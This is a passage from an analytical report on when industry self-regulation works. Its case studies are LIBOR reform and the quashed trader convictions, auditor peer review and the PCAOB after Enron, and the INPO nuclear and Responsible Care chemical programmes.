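Wheatley found that the BBA's governance depended too heavily on the panel banks, and most respondents agreed. Many pointed out that a lobby group could not credibly discipline the banks it represented. Wheatley recommended that an independent committee run a tender to find a new administrator, which would check submissions against market data. The administrator's oversight committee would include both LIBOR users and submitting banks, and would publish its membership and minutes.

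But he wanted the new administrator to be private. He argued that a public body would have less incentive to adapt the rate to its users' needs, and that taking over LIBOR might oblige governments to take over other benchmarks too. Regulation would act as a "back-stop" to private administration. He therefore kept the argument that self-regulation draws on industry expertise, but moved LIBOR closer to delegated self-regulation by giving a regulator the power to write rules, inspect and fine.

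Several of his other proposals dealt with motive and opportunity:

- Banks would base their answers on real transactions where they could, keep records and have outside auditors check them.
- The BBA would wait three months before publishing each bank's answers, which would make a high figure less embarrassing and give would-be manipulators less to work with.
- It would stop publishing rates for currencies and periods with too few loans to support them.

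The UK Government accepted the recommendations in full. The Financial Services Act 2012 made it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false or misleading statement for use in setting a benchmark. Submitting to LIBOR and administering it became regulated activities in 2013. In 2014 the BBA handed LIBOR over to ICE Benchmark Administration, part of the group that owns the New York Stock Exchange.

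Better policing could not solve a problem that Wheatley had described in detail. Banks had largely stopped lending to one another without collateral for more than a few days, so for many currencies and periods there were hardly any loans to measure, and even an honest submitter had to guess. LIBOR closed in stages, which explains why BusinessLIVE dates its phase-out to 2023 while Keystone-ATS's *La justice britannique annule les condamnations de cinq ex-traders* dates its final abolition to 2024.

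### The quashed convictions

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud in Britain, charged 20 people over LIBOR and EURIBOR between 2013 and 2019. Nine were convicted and 11 acquitted. The new offence did not exist when the conduct took place, so prosecutors used conspiracy to defraud, an old and much-criticised common-law offence.

The first defendant was Tom Hayes, who had traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and Citigroup. He was sentenced to 14 years in prison in 2015, later reduced to 11, and served five and a half. Hayes admitted asking submitters for rates that suited his trades. He argued that several rates could be honest answers on any given day, and that he had only tried to get the one that helped him most. The judge left him with almost no defence by telling the jury that, as a matter of law, a rate could not be genuine or honest if the submitter had taken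 any account of commercial interests.

On 23 July 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed the convictions of Tom Hayes and of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader convicted over EURIBOR. The court held that a submission was a statement of opinion, so it was false only if the submitter did not hold that opinion. The jury should have decided whether he did. The court said there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted the two men, but the Serious Fraud Office decided against a retrial.

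The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Court of Appeal praises CCRC as five city traders’ convictions are quashed* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more men on 7 October 2026. Two days later the court quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty. Ridley, in *Un tribunal londonien annule la condamnation pour manipulation des taux d'intérêt*, counts eight quashed convictions. The one remaining of the nine is that of Peter Johnson, who also pleaded guilty. The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) described both his conviction and Bittar's as safe, before Bittar's was quashed.

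These rulings do not change the conclusion that regulation failed. The fines rested on regulators' own rules and powers, and the appeals did not reopen them. Lowballing by banks was separate from what Hayes had requested. The judgment even strengthens the case against the BBA's arrangements. Prosecutors had accused Hayes of disregarding the panel banks' duties under the BBA's definition of LIBOR, but when his lawyers objected, the prosecutors said they were not claiming that the definition imposed legally enforceable duties. The courts then took ten years to settle whether a self-interested answer to the BBA's question was necessarily dishonest.

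The rulings weaken the idea that prison would have deterred manipulation if prosecutors had acted sooner. They may also matter for the 2012 offence, which likewise depends on a false or misleading statement. A submitter who honestly believed that 4.29% and 4.30% were both fair answers, and chose the one his traders wanted, might still have a defence. A regulator that can ban the practice in its rules and inspect the bank's messages does not have to prove what the submitter believed.

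## American auditors: peer review and its replacement after Enron

Since the 1930s, companies that sell shares to the American public have had to hire an outside accountant to audit their annual accounts. Investors rely on the auditor's opinion, but the company chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor who objects to a client's figures risks losing the client. From 1977 to 2002 the profession policed itself mainly through peer review, in which audit firms examined one another.

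### What a peer review examined

In 1977 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether the government should regulate auditors. The Penn Central railroad had gone bankrupt, and earlier hearings had revealed that some companies hid foreign bribes from their auditors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's trade association, set up its own scheme as an alternative to legislation, as Charles Bowsher told the Senate in 2002. Bowsher was the last chairman of the Public Oversight Board (POB), which was supposed to represent the public interest in the scheme.

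Firms joined through a branch of the AICPA called the SEC Practice Section, which was not part of the SEC despite its name. Membership was voluntary, but the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002) reports about 1,200 member firms, including nearly all that audited public companies.

Every three years, each member hired another accounting firm to review its quality controls, the procedures meant to stop a bad audit before the firm signed it. These included having a second partner read the work and checking that no partner owned shares in a client. The reviewers judged the design of the controls, then visited offices and checked a sample of audit files to see whether staff followed them. They issued a clean, modified or adverse report, sometimes with a letter suggesting improvements. A committee of the Practice Section could then order corrections. Between 1978 and mid-2001,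 it told firms 137 times to bring in an outside consultant, for example to check financial statements before the firm approved them.

The POB had five members from business, law and public service. It monitored and commented on the reviews. Its staff looked at every review, though often only at the report and selected papers.

A clean report covered a firm's system and gave no assurance about any particular audit. Reviewers normally left out audits that were the subject of a lawsuit. A separate committee considered those, but it could not compel testimony, did not interview the people who had done the audit, and only occasionally saw their working papers. It could refer individuals it suspected to the AICPA's ethics division, which waited for the litigation to end, often for several years.

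The profession therefore scrutinized an audit that had gone badly enough to reach court less closely than a routine one. Firms had some reason to be wary, because no legal privilege kept an investigator's findings from people suing them. Even so, the committee found signs of fraud by management in 65 of 177 closed cases and questioned the auditors' work in 34 of those. Its summary named neither the companies nor the auditors.

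### Whether the reports meant anything

John Burton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, warned Congress in 1978 that people would probably see peer review as "mutual back scratching". Bowsher thought the early reviews had brought major improvements at firms of all sizes. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in 1996 that most firms had effective controls, but it based that conclusion on the peer reviews' own results.

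Academic studies give better evidence. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, examined about a thousand peer review opinions and found that audit firms gained clients after clean reports and lost them after modified or adverse ones. Clients evidently considered the reports informative. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, used records from a malpractice insurer for accountants and found that firms with more weaknesses identified in peer review were more likely to face malpractice claims.

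Both results count against Burton's prediction, but they mostly concern small and regional firms. Five large firms audited most big companies, and their peer review reports were less useful for telling them apart. In January 2000 the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of the rules on auditor independence, which limit financial ties between auditors and their clients. Some were minor. The firm's next peer review, carried out that year, still ended in a clean report with a letter of comments.

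The large firms also reviewed one another. In 2001 Deloitte & Touche reviewed Arthur Andersen, KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young, and Ernst & Young reviewed McGladrey & Pullen. Of the three firms reviewed, only McGladrey & Pullen received a modified report. Because so few firms were of comparable size, a firm that reviewed a rival harshly could expect to need its rivals' goodwill later. In 2000 a panel on audit quality recommended that reviewers treat the Public Oversight Board, rather than the firm under review, as their main client, but the profession's peer review committee rejected the recommendation.

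### The dispute over money

In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant asked the POB to conduct special reviews of whether audit firms obeyed the independence rules. The POB agreed and began preliminary work. On 3 May 2000 the SEC Practice Section, whose members' dues funded the POB, said it would not pay for the reviews. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary and the POB's longest-serving member, called the refusal "the worst incident in my 17 years".

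A month later, the five largest firms agreed with the SEC that the POB should do narrower reviews. By January 2002 the POB still had not been able to start them. The firms had not supplied documents it had requested the previous July or settled the terms on which it would keep the information confidential. The POB had also spent more than a year negotiating a formal charter, which initially capped its funding at $5.2 million.

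According to the POB's report, several of the five firms supported the board, but the others could still withhold money and papers. The board therefore lacked both independence and access, even though its members were eminent and, by the end, openly critical of the profession.

### Andersen's clean report

In November 2001 Deloitte was less than a week from the closing meeting of its review of Andersen when Enron, an energy company and one of Andersen's largest clients, announced that it would restate four years of accounts. Deloitte extended the review to audits at Andersen's Houston office, which had handled Enron and was not in the original sample. It also checked Andersen's guidance and training on the kinds of transaction involved in the restatement.

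Deloitte did not look at the Enron audits, because shareholders had already sued. The POB's staff spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with Deloitte's decision to issue a clean report. Deloitte presented its findings to Andersen in December, the month Enron filed for bankruptcy.

The report may have been right that Andersen had sound procedures and followed them on most of its audits. But investors wanted to know whether Andersen had resisted pressure from Enron, and the scheme's rules kept the reviewers from seeing the files that would have shown whether it had.

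On 17 January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new private regulator. He had discussed it with the AICPA and the five largest firms but not with the POB, which had asked to take part. Three days later the POB voted unanimously to disband. Bowsher (2002) wrote to Pitt that the board could no longer oversee the profession effectively and that "it would mislead the public to seem to do so". He compared the decision to an auditor resigning from a client.

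The SEC also bore some responsibility. Its staff had been able to inspect peer review files since 1982, and its annual reports in some earlier years had assessed whether the reviews were working, but the reports for 2000 and 2001 did not. In May 2002 GAO called the self-regulatory system "broken" and said that the SEC's oversight of it had not adequately protected the public either.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

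In June 2002, WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, disclosed a huge accounting fraud. Without that disclosure, Congress might have settled for a milder reform. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), became law on 30 July (GAO, 2002).

| Task | Before 2002 | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Another accounting firm, every three years | PCAOB staff, every year for firms with more than 100 public clients and at least every three years for the others |
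| Auditing standards | An AICPA board made up mostly of practising auditors | The PCAOB, with the SEC's approval |
| Discipline | Committees without power to compel evidence | The PCAOB, which can demand documents and testimony, fine firms and bar them |
| Money | Dues from audit firms | A compulsory levy on public companies and, later, on brokers and dealers |

The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation, but it is closer to a government agency than to an SRO, because the SEC appoints its five members and only two of them may be accountants. The levy for 2026 is $306.0 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million, according to the SEC (2026). Audit firms can no longer stop an investigation by refusing to fund it. The PCAOB's whole budget of $362.1 million is about 70 times the POB's old ceiling, although that comparison ignores inflation and what firms used to spend on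 reviewing each other.

### Evidence on the inspections

Some foreign governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so auditors who faced inspection could be compared with auditors who did not. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, made this comparison for foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect issued more warnings that a client might not survive, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls and allowed less manipulation of earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. Countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways, but the result is fairly strong evidence that the threat of inspection improves audits.

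Inspection also drove out weak audit firms. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the Act and were generally worse than those that stayed. Their exit left small companies with fewer auditors to choose from.

The old system may have been better at informing clients about the quality of audit firms. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, found that companies had changed auditors in response to peer reviews but did not do so in response to PCAOB reports. The PCAOB gives no overall verdict on a firm, and the Act keeps the PCAOB's criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This encourages firms to fix problems, but it leaves clients and investors knowing less about which firms had them.

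After poor inspection results, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, and from 2015 some of its senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. They then reviewed and improved those audit files before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner reported it. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over the leaks and staff cheating on training tests.

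The case is embarrassing for the PCAOB because one of the leaks came from an employee who still worked there. It also suggests that the firm feared the inspections. But when a firm has advance warning of an inspection, even without the inspector's consent, the inspector learns only how well the firm can prepare.

### The PCAOB since 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work to the SEC and ended the levy. Supporters wanted to remove an overlapping regulator, while opponents feared the loss of experienced inspectors. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that the provision did not belong in a budget bill that could pass by a simple majority, so the Senate dropped it.

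The SEC could still reshape the PCAOB through its powers over appointments and money. In January, the SEC (2026) named a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other new members. Logothetis retired from Ernst & Young in 2019 after 40 years there. He knows the work well, but critics of the old system might reasonably have preferred someone with less history at a firm he now oversees. The SEC also cut the chairman's pay by 52%. The PCAOB has set a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). If the SEC approves it, the PCAOB will have about 12% less to spend than in 2025.

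Other changes affect the substance of the PCAOB's work. In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In September it voted to relax QC 1000, its new standard for firms' quality controls (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*), and the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November. Logothetis plans to have inspectors spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control (Vien, *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*).

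Peer reviewers also concentrated on systems, and Andersen's system passed. There is a reasonable case for the change, because inspectors can read only a small fraction of a big firm's files, while a better system could improve all of its audits. PCAOB inspectors also have powers that Deloitte's reviewers lacked, and they do not work for a rival firm that expects to be reviewed itself. But if they open fewer files, they will have fewer chances to find bad audits that a system good on paper did not prevent.

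Enforcement against auditors may be moving from the PCAOB to the SEC. The PCAOB brought fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024, and the SEC has been hiring for a new group that will pursue auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, complained that firms "slow roll" PCAOB cases because the law keeps them confidential until they end. The SEC can make its cases public sooner and take auditors to court. However, it has lost 18% of its staff, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*.

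On 30 September this year, a federal court in Washington rejected a challenge by two anonymous auditors to the PCAOB's disciplinary powers, according to *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (Plotnick, 2026).

### The client still pays

Sarbanes-Oxley changed who pays the inspector, but companies still pay their own auditors. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen would have risked losing these fees, that year and in later years, if it had rejected Enron's accounts. Accepting them would probably hurt Andersen only if Enron collapsed and someone sued. Andersen eventually lost its clients and stopped auditing public companies in August 2002, but that did not help Enron's shareholders. Andersen's rivals lost little business because they took over many of its clients.

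The POB's final report describes a related worry, that firms treated audits as "loss leaders" for selling more profitable consulting. The Act bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit and requires firms to change the partner in charge of each audit after five years. It also requires the auditor to be hired by the audit committee, a group of directors who must be independent of the company's managers.

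This helps, but managers still have some influence. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that informal discussions with management still play a meaningful part in how the chairs judge an auditor. Managers therefore help to decide whether the auditor who checks their figures has done a good job.

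The POB wanted to go further and make companies change audit firms every seven years, with limits on dismissing one sooner. An auditor has less to gain from pleasing a client it must soon lose. Opponents object that a new firm needs time to understand a complicated company and may miss more in its first years. Congress did not adopt the idea.

In *Statement In Connection With The 2025 AICPA Conference*, Hohl (2025) said his office was watching private equity investment in audit firms, which can bring in capital but also creates risks for audit quality and independence.

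The best evidence on what happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor comes from environmental audits rather than financial ones. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

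The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. It is still relevant to any industry in which firms hire their own examiners, including AI developers that engage outside auditors. It would be difficult to copy for large American companies, because an audit of a multinational bank has no standard price and only four firms are big enough for most such work. Some of them may already be selling the bank consulting services that disqualify them from auditing it.

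## Two industry safety programmes: nuclear operators and chemical makers

In 1979, two years after American auditors began reviewing one another, the companies that ran the country's nuclear power plants set up a similar scheme, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March of that year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar stuck valve eighteen months earlier, but the lesson never reached Three Mile Island. INPO's directors told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, that many in the industry had realised within weeks of the accident that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety.

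In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical makers' trade association responded in 1988 with a programme called Responsible Care. INPO has a reputation as a success and the early Responsible Care as a failure, although researchers have much better data on Responsible Care.

### How INPO works

The companies that operate reactors fund INPO directly. Its first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an excellent safety record. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* credits much of INPO's effectiveness to its contact with workers, managers and senior executives at each company.

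INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. A team that includes staff from other operators spends about two weeks at a plant, watching people work and checking equipment and records. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO makes follow-up visits to plants with poor ratings and schedules their next full evaluation sooner. It also circulates reports of mishaps so that other operators can train for them.

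INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, and it relies heavily on embarrassment. At a closed annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, INPO's president has shown them one another's ratings by name. An executive whose plant is rated 5 sits among people who know that an accident at that plant could damage their own businesses.

Insurance adds a financial penalty. The operators' mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, every operator must also contribute if the damages from one company's accident exceed that company's cover. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that the operators therefore insure each other, and calls the arrangement a "suicide pact". But in 1979 the most an operator could owe was $5 million per reactor, a modest sum for a large utility.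 The operators probably worried more about public opposition and the NRC, which had ordered companies whose reactors came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's to shut them down for modifications.

### Philadelphia Electric and Peach Bottom

INPO's dealings with companies are normally secret, but one case is well documented. Austin, the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, forwarded to the NRC a letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, setting out three years of complaints about the company's Peach Bottom plant (Austin 1988).

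In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that performance at the plant was declining. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and rated it 5. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". According to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, the evaluators had listed 431 shortcomings. The company's managers were so defensive about the findings that INPO sent a special letter about their attitude. In April 1986 Pate met the two most senior executives privately, because operators had mishandled the rods that control the reaction and the company had not trained them on similar mistakes at other plants.

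The NRC was also putting pressure on the company and fined it $200,000 in June 1986 over operators' errors. That autumn INPO raised the plant's rating slightly, to a 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. Stello (1988) writes in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* that the order followed early findings from the NRC's own investigation. By then INPO had criticised the plant for more than two years without securing lasting improvement, and nothing in Pate's chronology suggests that INPO knew about the sleeping before the NRC did.

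INPO became more forceful after the shutdown. It formed an industry panel to advise on the recovery, and in August Pate told a committee of the company's board that the company had not changed its basic approach to running nuclear plants. In September INPO rated the plant 5 again, and the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, also rebuked the executives, in what his spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The rebukes seem to have had little immediate effect. In October the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganised.

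INPO could inspect the plant regularly, but it also had no power to make the company hand over documents. In December it asked to see the company's interviews with staff about the sleeping, and the company refused. The company gave way only after Pate insisted that INPO had an inherent right to know the facts, and then let one INPO manager read the papers at its headquarters. The papers, about seven inches of files, described worse conduct than the company had admitted to INPO. One witness reported an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and others described video games and rubber-band fights.

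Pate sent his letter to the board committee in January 1988. Austin assured the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues" and resigned five days later. The chief executive left in April. Three Mile Island Alert attributes his departure directly to INPO's criticism.

The plant stayed closed until April 1989. A company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million, while the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million for the company's management failures. The power to close the plant was therefore a much stronger sanction than the fine, and only the NRC had it. INPO contributed by telling the board, in detail, that senior management was at fault as well as the operators. Directors may have found this harder to dismiss because it came from their own industry.

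### INPO's record

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the most influential account of INPO. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at one plant would harm them all. Rees interviewed more than a hundred people and concluded that INPO had done a great deal to change an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. Interviews are a good way to learn how peer pressure works, but they can't measure how much safer it made the plants, and people in the industry had reason to speak well of a body the industry had created.

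American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Output is an imperfect measure of safety, although a plant that seldom breaks down is usually better maintained. It is also hard to credit INPO with all of the improvement, because output rose about twice as much in the 1990s as in the 1980s, and in the later years competition in electricity markets gave owners another reason to keep their plants running.

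The NRC had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* emphasises the tighter rules and the protest movements whose members learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. Every operator joined INPO, so no group of similar American plants faced the NRC's rules and the protesters without also facing INPO's evaluations.

Some critics also doubted that the NRC was strict enough to deserve the credit. POGO, a group that investigates waste and misconduct in government, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing from at least some plants in its 1996 report *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* The NRC had declared some of these issues resolved as early as 1978. If POGO was right, INPO may have mattered more than the NRC's formal rules suggest, or the plants may have been less safe than their output implied.

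The most serious counter-evidence came from the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in March 2002 that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The corrosion had developed over several years, during which INPO regularly evaluated the plant. The NRC had inspectors on site and had let the company postpone a safety inspection by several weeks. INPO and the NRC both missed the problem, which makes the pairing of an industry body with a public backstop much less reassuring.

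Confidentiality makes such failures hard to study. INPO keeps its ratings and evaluation reports from the public, on the theory that staff will speak more openly if their words cannot appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold reports INPO had given it voluntarily. The argument for secrecy has some merit, but people who live near a plant cannot find out that INPO has rated it a 5. At Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania's governor had to order the company and INPO to release their files, and the company appealed before agreeing to give the state access. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from testing whether poor ratings predict accidents.

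### Responsible Care's codes

The chemical makers wanted to repair their reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careless companies damaged the reputation of careful ones. Nash, who studies such programmes, points out that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

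Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, had to adopt Responsible Care. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices covering pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, transport, customers' use of products, and emergency planning with neighbours. But companies could leave the association, and many chemical makers had never belonged to it.

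King and Lenox stress in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes specified what companies had to do but not what results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a dirty production process or, in principle, by using less paper in its offices.

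Each member assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside the company had to check it. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because American antitrust law limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another.

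A campaign group tested the programme in 1992 by phoning 192 participating plants and asking nine questions about safety and environmental policies that the plants were supposed to make public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% of the plants responded and 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced peer review in 1996, but the reviewers did not look for breaches of the law. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

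### The effect on pollution

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

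Members of Responsible Care were bigger and better known than other chemical companies, and they polluted more for their size and branch of the industry. From 1990 to 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to similar plants. In the main company-level estimate, non-members' annual percentage cuts in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' grew by about two. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, nearly halved over the period studied, but apparently not because of Responsible Care.

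The study gives stronger evidence that the programme did not help than that it did harm. Members may have looked worse because they reported their emissions more carefully. When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But this estimate of the programme's effect relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

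In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also criticise the plant output data that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size in earlier years. They warn that a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report a ratio of 0.8, 8 or 80.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's main concern was that companies choose whether to join. A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join for the good publicity, which would make the programme look worse than it is. They therefore looked for factors that affect a company's decision to join but should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. In their example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. If pollution in Louisiana then changed, the programme would be a likely cause. The method assumes that plants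 in the same company don't learn from one another. If Dow used a technique from New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, the estimate would be misleading.

The draft covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found no significant effect on pollution, with a likely range from 2% less pollution per employee to 12% more. The 2013 version covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms and estimated that the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. This is a large effect, because pollution at all plants was falling by about 4% a year. The difference between the two versions suggests that the size of the harm is uncertain, but neither found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

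### Accidents and compulsory certification

The same two economists reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 participating plants, a reduction of 69%. They counted only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital.

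The 69% figure looks too high, though the programme probably did prevent some accidents in its early years. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that participating plants had more accidents than the others, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The benefit appears only after the statistical model adjusts for the greater danger of the plants that joined, and it is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. A simpler method, which matched participating plants with similar ones outside, put the benefit at 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the model's estimate. Li and colleagues found no significant reduction between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up.

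Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible reason why a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. An explosion destroys the company's own property and raises its insurance costs, and managers can make one less likely by focusing more on safety. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the company may get little in return if the emissions are legal.

By 2002 the association was replacing the programme's weakest features. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of Responsible Care responded to Lenox's research by pointing to a modernised management system and outside checks on a new security programme. The association approved compulsory certification that June. From 2005, each member had to have an outside auditor certify its management system and had to renew the certificate every three years. The Tuck School of Business's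 *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that King believed his work with Lenox had helped bring about the change. He also listed impartial checks, often by third parties, among the features of successful programmes.

Two later studies compared members with other chemical makers before and after certification became compulsory:

- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable average effect on emissions.
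- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

Neither result proves that certification achieved nothing, and serious accidents are rare enough that a modest benefit would be hard to detect. Still, the results are disappointing for the reform that critics had wanted most. One likely reason is that the auditors certified a company's management system rather than its emissions. A chemical company can have a sound procedure for setting pollution targets and still set easy ones. Peer reviewers of accounting firms had the same limitation when they gave Arthur Andersen a clean report.

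### Why the two programmes differed

INPO and the early Responsible Care differed on nearly all of the six conditions.

| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every American nuclear operator | About 160 of roughly 1,500 chemical companies in 1996 |
| Independence | A separate institute with its own staff, but industry directors and money | A trade association whose board came from chemical companies |
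| Access | Regular plant visits, but no power to demand documents | Self-assessment, with peer review from 1996 |
| Sanctions | Embarrassment before other chief executives, and higher insurance costs | Gentle pressure, and an expulsion power that the association had not used by 2000 |
| Public backstop | The NRC, which could close a plant | Agencies that enforced pollution and safety laws, but not the codes |
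| Shared stake | Fear that one accident could threaten every reactor | A damaged reputation, which the industry could also try to repair through publicity |

King and Lenox considered the NRC's role as a backstop especially important. They report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then inspected the plant and closed it. INPO could therefore threaten a stubborn company with NRC action, a more serious penalty than embarrassment. The NRC did not always need INPO's help, however. Pate's chronology of Peach Bottom shows the NRC acting there on its own investigation.

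The industries also differed in ways the table doesn't show. Most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor. State regulators set their prices and often let them recover the cost of improvements from customers. Chemical makers competed with each other and with companies outside the programme. Nuclear operators also ran a few similar types of reactor, which made it easier for one company's staff to judge another's work. Chemical companies' operations varied more, so an inspector from a paint factory might have little useful advice for a maker of industrial gases.

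Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because INPO had a small industry, a strong regulator, an insurance penalty and little competition, while Responsible Care had none of these. INPO might have worked nearly as well without the insurance penalty, or the NRC might have achieved most of the improvement without INPO.

Changes and differences within Responsible Care are more informative because much else stayed the same. Adding outside certification had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents, which suggests that checking a company's management systems is not enough when failing the check has few consequences for the company. If the early reduction in accidents was real, the same weakly enforced codes worked better where companies had their own financial reasons to improve.

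INPO's success is less impressive as a model for other industries because a reactor accident can bankrupt the owner. INPO was asking companies to prevent accidents they already had good reason to fear, whereas Responsible Care also asked companies to spend money on reducing legal emissions that mainly harmed other people.

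## The conditions under which self-regulation works

Economists usually explain rule-breaking by comparing what a firm gains from a breach with what it can expect to lose. Call the chance of detection p, the penalty F and the gain g. A firm that cares only about money complies when

p × F ≥ g

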